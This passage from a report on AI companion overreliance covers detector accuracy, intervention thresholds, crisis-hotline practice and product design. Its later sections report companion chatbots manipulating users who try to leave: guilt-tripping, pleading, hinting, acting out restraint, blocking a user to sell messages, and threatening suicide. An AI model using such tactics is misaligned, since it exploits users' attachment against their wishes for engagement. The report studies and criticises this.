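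No combination detected compulsive return or no longer needing other people. The data included only one example of the first and five of the second, so this result is weak evidence of what software could do with more data. The gap is still serious because these two behaviours come closest to the compulsion and exclusivity that distinguish overreliance from ordinary reliance. The detectors did well on claims that the companion is irreplaceable, but a contented user with plenty of friends might say that too. Software can recognise loss of autonomy in messages better than the other two marks of overreliance, because it shows when users ask the companion to make personal judgements for them. To detect compulsion, Nguyen and colleagues suggest looking at long-term usage and asking people.

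### Why patterns matter more than single messages

Most of the 14 behaviours mean little when they occur once. Asking a companion whether one is overthinking a quarrel, for example, is ordinary advice-seeking. One man in the sample repeatedly asked a character called Psychologist how to interpret a girl's behaviour, and eventually asked whether he should go on living his life as before. A woman told her companion that she would hold it responsible if her relationship ended badly, and that she felt she had nobody else to turn to. These cases are worrying because the behaviours are repeated or combined. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend that providers respond to recurring patterns.

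*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real-world use of AI models can disempower people, similarly found that the more severe a user's reliance and dependency, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them. But neither study shows that a pattern predicts later harm. The conversations donated to Nguyen and colleagues were mostly too short to track how anyone's reliance developed.

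Waiting for a pattern also reduces false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages and its errors are independent. A user who sends 200 ordinary messages then has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. If the provider acts only after six flags, the chance of acting wrongly drops below 2%. A user who shows the behaviour in 20 of 200 messages would still be identified, because a detector that catches 80% of such messages would flag about 16 of them, well over the threshold.

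In practice, a detector's errors are not independent. If it attributes a fictional character's words to the novelist who wrote them, it will probably do so every day, and the false flags will look like a pattern of dependence. Counting flags reduces the effect of random errors but not of repeated errors like this one, and it requires a long history, which many users don't have.

### Two other detectors

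Phang and colleagues searched for emotional cues on a much larger scale than Nguyen and colleagues, in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. No person read the conversations. The team used 25 classifiers, each a prompt asking a language model about one cue. Five broad classifiers first checked a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or possible dependence. If one of them detected its cue, the system then ran the related narrower classifiers, which looked for cues such as affectionate language or a pet name.

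For most cues, most of the heavy users studied almost never triggered the classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often. Phang and colleagues treat the results as a description of overall usage rather than as precise judgements about single conversations. They checked each classifier against only a small set of examples.

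*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a detector meant to intervene during a conversation. It looks for parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a character. After every message, the model Claude Opus 4.1 reads the whole conversation five times and votes each time on whether such a relationship is present. The researchers tested the detector on 30 dialogues that Claude had written. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed only sycophancy, meaning the chatbot flattered or agreed too readily, and ten showed neither.

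When all five votes had to agree, the detector flagged all ten parasocial dialogues and none of the other 20. With a simple majority, it also flagged six of the sycophantic dialogues. When one vote was enough, it flagged nine of the sycophantic dialogues and three of the ordinary ones. At least for this detector, a chatbot's flattery is easy to confuse with a user's attachment.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform with real people. Claude both wrote and judged the dialogues, and it probably wrote more obvious cases than real users would supply. The sample was also very small: with no false alarms in 20 dialogues, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The method uses about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot, so a provider that already spends more on computing than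 it earns would struggle to afford running it on every message.

### How many users there are to find

The usefulness of any detector depends on the base rate of dependence. The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed heightened attachment. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week, given more than 800 million users at the time. OpenAI does not seem to have published updated figures by December 2026.

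OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the condition is rare. Suppose OpenAI had simply counted the users its system flagged, and the system caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.15% of users even if only 0.06% had the condition. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the true figure is higher or lower than the estimate.

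The estimate also does not carry over to other services. It covers a general assistant that most people use for things other than companionship, and it measures heightened attachment, which is not necessarily overreliance. The base rate is probably higher on a dedicated companion app, but the 63.2% from Nguyen and colleagues is far too high to use instead because it includes anyone who ever confided in their companion.

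### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a provider has a million users, 0.15% of whom are overreliant, and its detector catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false-positive rate). The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's estimate for attachment, and the 90% and 1% are assumptions.

- Of the 1,500 overreliant users, the detector flags 1,350.
- Of the remaining 998,500, it wrongly flags 9,985.
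- Its precision is therefore 1,350 out of 11,335, or 12%.

About seven out of eight flagged users would not be dependent. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 1,350 true flags and about 999 false ones, raising precision to 57%. Detecting every dependent user would add only 150 true flags in this example, so a provider that wants to improve precision should concentrate on avoiding false positives.

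The next table shows precision at other base rates, again assuming that the detector catches 90% of real cases.

| Share of users who are overreliant | Precision with 1% false positives | Precision with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 12% | 57% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% |

The same detector could be fairly reliable on a companion app where one user in 20 is overreliant, but wrong about most of the users it flags on a general assistant, where overreliance is rarer. A provider therefore can't assume that another company's detector will be as precise on its own users.

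The same problem affects the results from Nguyen and colleagues. To compare the detectors fairly, they tested each on a mix of one message with the behaviour to four without it. They warn that precision would be different in real use, where most of the behaviours are much rarer. For example, in 1,000 messages from such a mix, a detector with 90% precision and 90% recall would correctly flag 180 of the 200 that show the behaviour and wrongly flag 20 of the other 800, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If only 1% of messages showed the behaviour, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 900 correct flags and 2,475 wrong ones in 100,000 messages, so precision would fall to about 27%.

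The best detector of users depending on the AI for comfort had a precision of 79% and a recall of 78% on the test mix, but the behaviour appeared in 1.4% of user messages. If its false-positive rate stayed the same in ordinary conversations, about 18% of its flags would be correct. This is probably too pessimistic, because half of the test messages without the behaviour had been chosen to be difficult and showed some other sign of overreliance. If all its false positives came from those messages, about 56% of its flags in ordinary conversations would be correct.

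### How much evidence an intervention needs

A detector that is wrong seven times out of eight may still be good enough for some purposes. That depends on what the provider does with a flag. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user really is overreliant. Let *B* be the benefit of intervening if they are, and *C* the cost of intervening if they aren't, both compared with doing nothing. On average, intervening produces a gain of

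*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the provider should intervene when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a right intervention does as much good as a wrong one does harm, intervening is worthwhile when the probability that the user is dependent exceeds 50%. This threshold falls as the benefit grows and rises as the harm grows. The probability has to be the detector's precision among the provider's own users, since a model's confidence score may be badly wrong.

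A provider could ask a gentle question, such as whether the user is happy with how much time they spend with the companion. Users who are fine lose a few seconds and may be slightly annoyed, while the question might prompt those who aren't to change something. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold for asking is a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, that the user isn't fine, so even the detector with 12% precision is good enough.

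If a provider contacts a relative and turns out to be wrong about the user, it has revealed something the user may have told nobody else, and it can't take this back. The user may also never confide in anyone through the service again. Suppose the harm of contacting a relative wrongly is 80 and the benefit of doing so rightly is 20, twice the benefit of asking a question. The threshold is then 80%, and the detector falls short of it even at 57% precision. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would put the threshold for contacting a relative far above the one for asking a question. Nguyen and colleagues, who don't use the formula, also argue that more intrusive interventions should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify high-stakes action.

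The provider can also gather some of the missing evidence by asking users a question. Suppose it asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and 70% of the overreliant ones say yes, compared with 10% of the others. Those who say yes would include 945 overreliant users and about 999 others, so the probability that a user in this group is overreliant would be 49%, up from 12% among all flagged users. This is still too low to justify calling a relative, but it would support a milder step, such as offering the user a limit on late-night use. The question would also miss the 405 overreliant users who say no.

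Small harms add up if the provider asks too often. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of healthy users each week would flag 41% of them at least once over a year if its errors were independent. Some people would probably also get more false alarms than others. In the trial that Phang and colleagues analysed, participants who were lonelier at the start were more likely to trigger the classifiers. People with few others to talk to may therefore face the most unnecessary interventions, and they would also lose the most if an intervention spoiled the companion for them.

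The formula doesn't determine who should decide what counts as a cost. A provider could include its own lost subscriptions in *C*, which would raise every threshold, or add to *B* the lawsuits it might avoid, which would lower them. Neither belongs in a calculation about the user's welfare. Nguyen and colleagues want users and relevant experts to have a say in setting the thresholds, especially the people an intervention would affect.

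The thresholds also change when a life may be at stake. If contacting someone could prevent a death, *B* might be 2,000 instead of 20, and with the same cost of 80 the threshold falls from 80% to about 4%. The formula would then favour contact even if most such contacts would be mistaken. But it only compares acting with doing nothing. A provider can often have someone ask the user directly, and if this doesn't lose time that matters, asking first will usually be better than either.

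## How crisis hotlines decide when to intervene

Crisis hotlines have had to decide for decades when to involve someone else to prevent a death. They also have a lot of experience with callers who become dependent on the hotline itself, which is closer to the problem companion providers face. The best-documented hotline is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which Americans can call, text or message online. More than 200 independently run local centres respond, and the non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health administers the network with federal money. The lifeline received 23.3 million contacts between its launch in July 2022 and spring 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

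### The 988 Lifeline's policy, step by step

Every centre must follow the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), which the Lifeline last revised in June 2024. The definitions and the wording of the questions come from a companion document, the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024). Together they set out the following procedure:

1. The counsellor asks everyone about suicide. There are two questions: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can use their own words but should ask within about five minutes, or five to seven messages.
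2. If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor assesses four things: desire (whether they want to die), intent (whether they mean to act), capability (whether they could) and buffers (what holds them back, such as people they care about). If they have already harmed themselves, the counsellor first finds out whether a suicide attempt is under way.
3. The counsellor judges whether the risk is imminent, meaning that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon if nobody acts.
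4. If it is, the counsellor seeks the person's cooperation in staying safe, for instance by agreeing on ways to cope, people to contact and how to put dangerous objects out of reach.
5. The counsellor uses the least invasive step that will keep the person safe. A friend might stay with them, or a mobile crisis team of mental health workers might visit.
6. The counsellor sends emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when a person at imminent risk still can't or won't act to stay safe, or when an attempt is already under way. At that point sending them is compulsory.
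7. A supervisor is available at all hours and ideally approves the dispatch beforehand. Advice from a colleague of the same rank isn't enough.
8. The centre checks that responders reached the person, and a supervisor reviews every dispatch, voluntary or not, ideally within 72 hours and with the counsellor present.

The review form covers whether the counsellor tried to calm the situation, sought consent and exhausted the alternatives. It also covers psychiatric advance directives, documents in which people with a mental illness state what treatment they would want in a crisis. Centres must offer follow-up to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. The 988 Lifeline (2025) introduced this requirement after years of only recommending follow-up.

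The third step is the weakest part of the procedure because the Lifeline doesn't define "very soon". *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for Vibrant, acknowledges that two counsellors may judge the same caller differently. It also quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon's objection that the word "imminence" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists", since suicide risk can change from minute to minute.

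### How often counsellors send emergency services

Counsellors seldom use their last resort, which is sending emergency services without the caller's consent. Drapeau collected data volunteered by centres for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Counsellors at these centres sent emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls (2.0%), including calls where the person asked for an ambulance or agreed to one. They did so without consent on 16,402 calls, about one in 120.

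The chance is much higher once a counsellor considers the risk imminent. The same centres recorded 66,209 imminent-risk calls. Voluntary dispatches equalled 25.3% of that number and involuntary dispatches 24.8%. In a further 8.4%, responders couldn't find the person. These percentages are approximate because centres count dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may not belong to an imminent-risk call. But Drapeau also cites a 2012 study in which counsellors at eight centres filled in a form for each of 491 imminent-risk calls. The rate of dispatches without the caller's cooperation was almost the same, at 24.6%. Counsellors handled more than half of those calls without emergency services.

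Whether a caller is sent emergency services may also depend on which centre answers. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent them for 0.5% of its calls and another for 8.5%. A difference that large suggests that counsellors were applying different standards, though the second centre may also have had more callers in acute danger. The Lifeline had no common policy on imminent risk at the time.

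The hotline network adopted a policy on when to intervene because counsellors had been doing too little. When researchers listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent help in six of these cases and did not try to arrange a rescue in ten.

Today the public worries more about hotlines intervening unnecessarily than about their failing to intervene. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that calling 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital and 23% that they might be jailed. NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 & Policy Priorities* (2026), a poll for the National Alliance on Mental Illness, found that LGBTQ+ people were especially likely to worry about a police response (69%, against 49%).

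These fears are out of proportion to the 2% of calls that end in a dispatch, but they affect whether people call. Each unwanted visit may discourage other people from calling, which helps explain why the Lifeline sets such a high bar for overriding a refusal, even when a life may be at stake.

### The case against sending help without consent

The fullest case against the policy comes from Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline for transgender people that does not send emergency services without consent. In *The Problem with 988*, which Trans Lifeline helped fund, Leigh, Latty and colleagues make three main arguments, drawing on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises.

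Critics argue that forced intervention harms the people it is supposed to protect. It can lead to police violence, involuntary hospitalisation, debt and lasting trauma, all of which can deepen a crisis, and the danger is greatest for people who are Black, LGBTQ+, disabled or poor. Critics also argue that callers don't know the risk, because 988 advertises itself as private and confidential without mentioning that a counsellor may send the police. Finally, they object that the public can't judge the practice without data. Their freedom of information requests for the number of involuntary interventions produced almost nothing. Drapeau's white paper provides some of the missing data but, as CBS News pointed out, doesn't show how many involuntary dispatches involved police and how many involved paramedics.

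Leigh and colleagues would end involuntary dispatch, suicide risk assessments and cooperation with the police. Their interviews are good evidence that involuntary dispatch can cause severe harm, but they can't establish how common that harm is or how many of the people subjected to dispatch would have died without it.

The Lifeline's reply, *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention …* (2024), concedes that police encounters can be dangerous, that they harm some groups disproportionately, and that an involuntary intervention can leave people traumatised, ashamed, in debt and less willing to seek help again. Counsellors must now learn about these harms in training. But the Lifeline still uses involuntary intervention, for three reasons. People considering suicide are usually ambivalent about dying, and someone who calls a suicide prevention service appears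 to be ambivalent too. Severe distress narrows their thinking, so they can't see other ways to end the pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further.

The argument from ambivalence is vulnerable to the complaint about advertising. Calling a suicide prevention line may well show that part of a person wants to live, but not that they accept a police visit they didn't know could happen. The other two reasons don't depend on what the caller expected. They amount to soft paternalism, which means overriding a choice because it isn't substantially voluntary, and they are most convincing when the impairment is likely to be temporary.

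Some evidence suggests that the Lifeline saves lives overall. Fortune (2026) reported on a study that found 11% fewer suicide deaths among young adults than expected in the two and a half years after 988 launched. The gap was larger in the ten states where calls had risen most, and England, which had no comparable new line, saw no similar change. The researchers couldn't be certain that 988 was the cause. Even if it was, the benefit may have come from the conversations rather than the small number of forced rescues. The dispatch data can't resolve this either, because they don't include what happened to people afterwards.

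Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the current policy, from 2022, had dropped the term "active rescue" but that "in a functional way, it is not that different" from the previous version.

### How Crisis Text Line orders its queue

Crisis Text Line, a separate American service that people text, uses software to decide whom its volunteers answer first. When the service launched in 2013, the software searched each person's opening messages for 50 words that staff had picked largely by instinct, such as "die" and "cut". Anyone who used one went to the top of the queue. As Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains, the list raised a false alarm for "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

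The service then trained a model on the opening messages of people whom counsellors had later rated as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was 90.2% accurate, with 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and a 13% lower miss rate. A later version, described in Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, used neural networks and identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. The service could then answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. More recently, Interconnected described AI triage as still part of the service.

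The 90.2% accuracy figure is hard to interpret by itself, because if 5% of texters were at imminent risk, a program that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. The 86% is more useful because it measures recall, but Crisis Text Line did not publish the matching precision. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* reports both measures for a similar system at an American telehealth company. In a test on 102,471 messages, the system caught 98% of crisis messages, and 66% of its flags were correct. Specialists took a median of nine hours to reach such messages before the system was introduced, and 8 to 13 minutes afterward.

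Many false alarms are tolerable when software only orders the queue. If it wrongly puts someone first, others wait slightly longer, and anyone it misses still reaches a counsellor. Staff decide whether to send an ambulance. *Text Psychometrics* describes counsellors asking, in order, about suicidal thoughts, a plan, the means to carry it out and whether the person intends to act within 48 hours. If the risk is high, they bring in a supervisor, who may contact emergency services if the person is in immediate danger and can't agree on a way to stay safe. A companion provider could similarly use a detector to decide which conversations a trained person should look at first.

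### People who call again and again

Frequent callers are the closest parallel hotlines have to users who depend on a companion AI. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton et al., 2016) analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline, over about 18 months. It defined a frequent caller as someone who called at a rate of about 20 times a month for more than a week. The 3% of callers who met this definition made 60% of the calls.

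The American figures are less extreme. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara and Côté, 2024) reports that 185 people called the predecessor of 988 at least 30 times in October 2020. They were 0.2% of callers and made 7% of calls. The American threshold was higher and covered a single month, which probably explains some of the difference. The count of 185 may also be too high, because some internet phone services route all their customers' calls through one number.

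Most of these callers have serious problems and few people to turn to. Pirkis and colleagues surveyed 69 frequent callers in Australia, of whom 86% said they regularly called to let the helpline know how they were feeling and 59% had nobody else to talk to. Only 39% were in an immediate crisis. In interviews with 19 of them, the researchers identified three types:

- "addicted" callers, who called out of habit and couldn't resist the urge;
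- support-seeking callers, who couldn't cope with constant stress alone;
- reactive callers, who rang when something upset them.

The first type resembles compulsive reliance on a companion, and the other two more closely resemble ordinary emotional reliance, but all three can produce the same number of calls. Pirkis and colleagues also found that anonymity and unlimited access encouraged people to keep calling. Companion apps usually offer unlimited access too, and chatbots don't tire however often someone uses them.

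Research on text-based counselling suggests that services can better tell repeat users apart by looking at the timing of their contacts as well as the number. *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) followed 26,910 users of Open Up, a service for young people in Hong Kong, for a year after their first contact. About a third came back. The researchers sorted these repeat users into three groups, episodic, intermittent and persistent-intensive, based on the time between their first and last contact, the number of contacts, and the number of days on which they made contact. More frequent and intensive use was associated with a higher risk of suicide.

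Mishara and Côté conclude that frequent callers are at risk of suicide about as often as other callers, while *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a guide from the crisis line network LifeLine International, describes them as more likely to be suicidal. Neither supports the common suspicion among helpline staff that these callers are merely bored or lonely.

### Limits, care plans and what became of the callers

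Hotlines limit frequent callers partly to keep the line open for others. Cahan (2023) reported in *How suicide prevention hotlines struggle with repeat callers*, for ABC News, that one 988 centre in Wisconsin was restricting some people to 20 minutes a call and others to three calls in a given period. Centres in 39 states had consulted Vibrant about such restrictions. The Wisconsin centre's manager argued that limits could also help callers learn to cope on their own, but Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, knew of "no evidence that restricting crisis mental health services leads to positive outcomes".

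The Lifeline's *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals* (2020, updated 2024) lets centres set limits on frequent callers. A limit should benefit the caller and not just the centre, and staff should work it out with the caller where possible. A supervisor should explain the limit and the reason for it, and ask the caller what has and hasn't helped. Centres may not block anyone. Counsellors must still ask about suicide every time, however often the person has said no. If the caller isn't suicidal, the counsellor and caller can agree on something to try before the caller calls back, such as 30 minutes of a distracting activity.

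LifeLine International is more sceptical of limits. Its guide says that denying service as punishment and setting discretionary limits are ineffective and may be harmful, and recommends talking honestly with people about their pattern of calls. It still favours managing frequent calling, which can also harm the caller if left unmanaged. It advises lines to get consent before keeping personal records on frequent callers.

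Experts disagree most sharply about whether a frequent caller should have a regular counsellor. The Lifeline advises against transferring callers to a favourite counsellor because this may encourage more calls. Mishara and Côté recommend letting callers keep these relationships where feasible. Pirkis and colleagues propose giving each frequent caller a specially trained worker and agreed calling times, perhaps starting with daily calls and tapering to once a month. Callers in acute crisis could still use the ordinary line. This plan would use a close relationship to help the caller become less dependent. It could work, but it could also give them a stronger reason to call.

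It is still unclear how helplines should best respond to frequent callers. Mishara, Côté and Dargis reviewed 27 studies in *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* and drew ten recommendations, including limits, dedicated helpers, individual plans and scheduled calls from the helpline. Hardly any of these recommendations had been tested properly. A few older trials reviewed by Pirkis and colleagues suggested that limits or a dedicated worker could reduce the number or length of calls and, less clearly, suicidality. In another programme, callers received 12 calls from trained helpers. Participants were satisfied and some improved, but the programme had no comparison group. Pirkis and colleagues called for a randomised trial of their own model in 2016, and ten years later LifeLine International still described it as a proposal.

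Ordinary service had discouraging results for frequent callers. Mishara and Côté studied 318 calls from 24 randomly chosen frequent callers to the American line. Over the month, 63% of the callers showed no noticeable change and three improved markedly. In a separate sample of 210 calls, counsellors expressed no empathy in 47%. They tended to treat each call as a new crisis and ask what the person would do right after the call, though many of the problems had lasted for years. Calls with more empathy seemed to help more, but there were too few to confirm this statistically. People may therefore keep returning to a service that is not very warm or helpful if it is always available and they have nowhere else to go.

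Mishara and Côté also found that 45% of one month's frequent callers made fewer than 30 calls the next month, sometimes because the centre had limited their calls. If a centre gave all its heaviest callers a new care plan, many would call less the following month even if the plan did nothing. A companion provider that intervened with its heaviest users would probably see a similar drop. To find out whether the intervention worked, the provider would need to compare these users with similar users it had left alone.

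### Which hotline rules suit a companion provider

Some hotline rules depend on the caller having asked for help. The Lifeline's Supplemental Guide justifies asking everyone about suicide because they contacted a suicide prevention service. A person who opens a companion app to flirt or write a story has not asked for help, and a provider that asked every user about suicide in every conversation would annoy most of them and perhaps teach them to answer automatically. But the rule still applies when a user's messages suggest suicidal thoughts, because asking directly is better than guessing from the text.

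Hotlines' rule on overriding a refusal doesn't carry over to attachment. It applies when a person may die very soon and may be unable to think clearly until the crisis passes. Overreliance usually develops over weeks or months, so a provider has time to ask, wait and ask again. The user's preference may also be long-standing. A widower who has talked to his AI companion every night for a year and says he prefers it to going out may be choosing unwisely, but he isn't in a passing state of mind.

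The preference for cooperation and the least invasive step suits cases of attachment even better than cases of suicide risk, because there is less pressure to act immediately. The same is true of the advice to talk openly with people about their pattern of use and let them help set any limit. A provider that does impose a limit should explain why and give notice, as the Lifeline expects its centres to do.

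Companion AI providers could also adopt hotlines' supervision and review, but only for serious steps. The centres in Drapeau's data together made about 27 dispatches a day, few enough for supervisors to examine each one. A large provider couldn't review every reminder its software shows. It could require a senior staff member to approve any contact with a relative or the emergency services, and review each case within days. The complaint about 988's advertising suggests that providers should also tell users in advance when the company might read their messages or contact someone else.

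The biggest difference between hotlines and companion providers is money. A hotline earns nothing from a longer call, and a frequent caller uses up staff time that others need, so hotlines are tempted to restrict people too much. Hotlines can still have commercial interests. Crisis Text Line promised changes in 2022 after an outcry over making money from its conversation data, though the petition *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics* called them insufficient. But a companion provider usually has more financial reason to leave heavy users alone. In both cases, limits should serve the user rather than the organisation, though a provider might break this principle by setting no limit at all.

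Hotlines' finances have also shaped what counts as success. Many of the studies measured whether people called less, which helps the hotline but may not help the caller. Mishara and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the benefit to callers instead. For companion users, that would mean measuring whether they sleep better, spend more time with other people or feel more in control, even if they talk to the companion as much as before.

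A user can have an unhealthy attachment and be in acute danger at the same time. Staff who have heard a frequent caller despair many times may stop taking it seriously, which is one reason the Lifeline requires them to ask about suicide on every call. A provider that had classed a user as merely dependent could make the same mistake. If that user appeared to be at imminent risk, most of the hotline procedure would apply, including sending emergency responders as a last resort. But the provider might have only an email address, and even the responders hotlines send sometimes never find the person.

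## What the software can do without a person

Unlike emergency responders, a provider can act without knowing where a user is. It can change the companion's replies, show a message on the screen or limit how long people chat. These measures are cheap and work at any hour. They also reach far more people than a team of counsellors could, so even a small design mistake affects a lot of users.

### Letting users say goodbye

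The mildest intervention is to remove features that deepen dependence. The provider can do this for everyone without working out who is dependent. Contented users lose very little, so the *C* / (*B* + *C*) threshold for such a change is close to zero.

Providers can start with what the companion writes when someone wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched chatbot conversations from three sources for 60 farewell expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, as did more than half of the longest conversations.

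Researchers audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the final replies for attempts to make the user stay. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained one. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. No real users took part and the apps may have changed since, but Flourish's result shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without trying to make the user stay.

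To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

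| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
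| Acting out physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

All five messages kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. The hint worked best and produced the paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement. The multiple is large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. The hint kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

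Many of the extra messages were second attempts to leave. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75.4% of participants repeated that they were going. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, while enjoyment did not. The experiment therefore shows that these replies delay people who want to leave. It can't show that they make anyone dependent, since participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. But even a short delay could matter to someone who tries every night to log off at midnight and fails.

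Providers can't rely on complaints to decide which tactics to remove. Pleading and acting out restraint made people want to quit the app, but the hint did not, even though it held them longest. A company that acted only on complaints would therefore keep the most effective tactic. It would do better to repeat the audit on its own companions before each release, which takes little more than a script and a few hours of reading.

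### Companions that need their users

Some AI companions make leaving difficult well before a user says goodbye. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that ended nearly every reply with a question, escalated the relationship unprompted and kept asking for reassurance. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who had decided to delete her app had second thoughts after reading her companion's farewell. Another woman tried to break up with a possessive character, which wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the message scared her enough to put her off AI relationships.

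Chen and Hiniker argue that such behaviour exploits people's instinct to look after their relationships, for the benefit of the product. Their best evidence is the case of a woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they argued. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. In other cases it is hard to tell whether anyone intended the behaviour. Another user had created the suicidal character, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book, and a language model can learn to imitate jealous lovers from fiction. The study included only 16 people, some of them found through public posts about their relationships, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. The provider can still prevent the behaviour, whatever its cause.

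In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas theorizes that displays of need are so hard to resist because they draw on two motives. People become attached to those who comfort them, and they feel responsible for those who seem to need comfort. A user who leaves a companion that appears distressed therefore gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas predicts that pleading will work better on more attached users, and that people who feel responsible for a companion will have less care left for other people.

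Both predictions still need testing. In the experiment with Jessie, guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed, and pleading was one of the least effective messages. But the theory concerns people who are already attached, so that result doesn't refute it. De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,160 people, to see whether a longer conversation made manipulation more effective. They found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes, but the only message they used was the hint, which appeals to curiosity rather than care. Users' accounts fit the theory better. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did.

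The provider could apply the rule against displays of need only to the user's real decisions. When the user says they are logging off, cancelling or going out with friends, the companion should accept it, even if its character wouldn't. Banning all displays of need would spoil a lot of fiction, because some users want a jealous vampire or a tragic prince, and one character can beg another to stay without harming anyone.

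Making the companion colder in general is a worse remedy. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the month. Of those who had used the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Turning off memory may not achieve much, since the trial also randomised whether the chatbot could draw on a user's earlier conversations and this made little difference to most outcomes. De Freitas would keep the companion available, validating and empathetic, but stop it from responding to goodbyes with guilt-tripping, restraint or distress. Namvarpour and colleagues would also let users delete memories or start afresh without emotional pressure.

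### Replies that support other relationships

A provider can also train its model to encourage contact with people. OpenAI did this in an October 2025 update to GPT-5, using a written guide to desirable and undesirable replies. It reported three results for emotional reliance:

- Psychiatrists and psychologists assessed 507 replies in difficult conversations. They found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.
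- An automated grader scored the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations and rated it 97% compliant with the guide, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5.
- In everyday use, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of the guide had become about 80% less frequent.

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the first two results don't describe ordinary chats. OpenAI also wrote the guide, built the grader and recruited the clinicians. The clinicians' assessment is the most independent of the three and shows the smallest improvement. Bad replies fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%, by the automated scores. The difference may be partly because the clinicians compared the update with another model. They also disagreed with each other on roughly a quarter of replies across all the mental health topics they assessed, so even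 experts don't share a clear standard.

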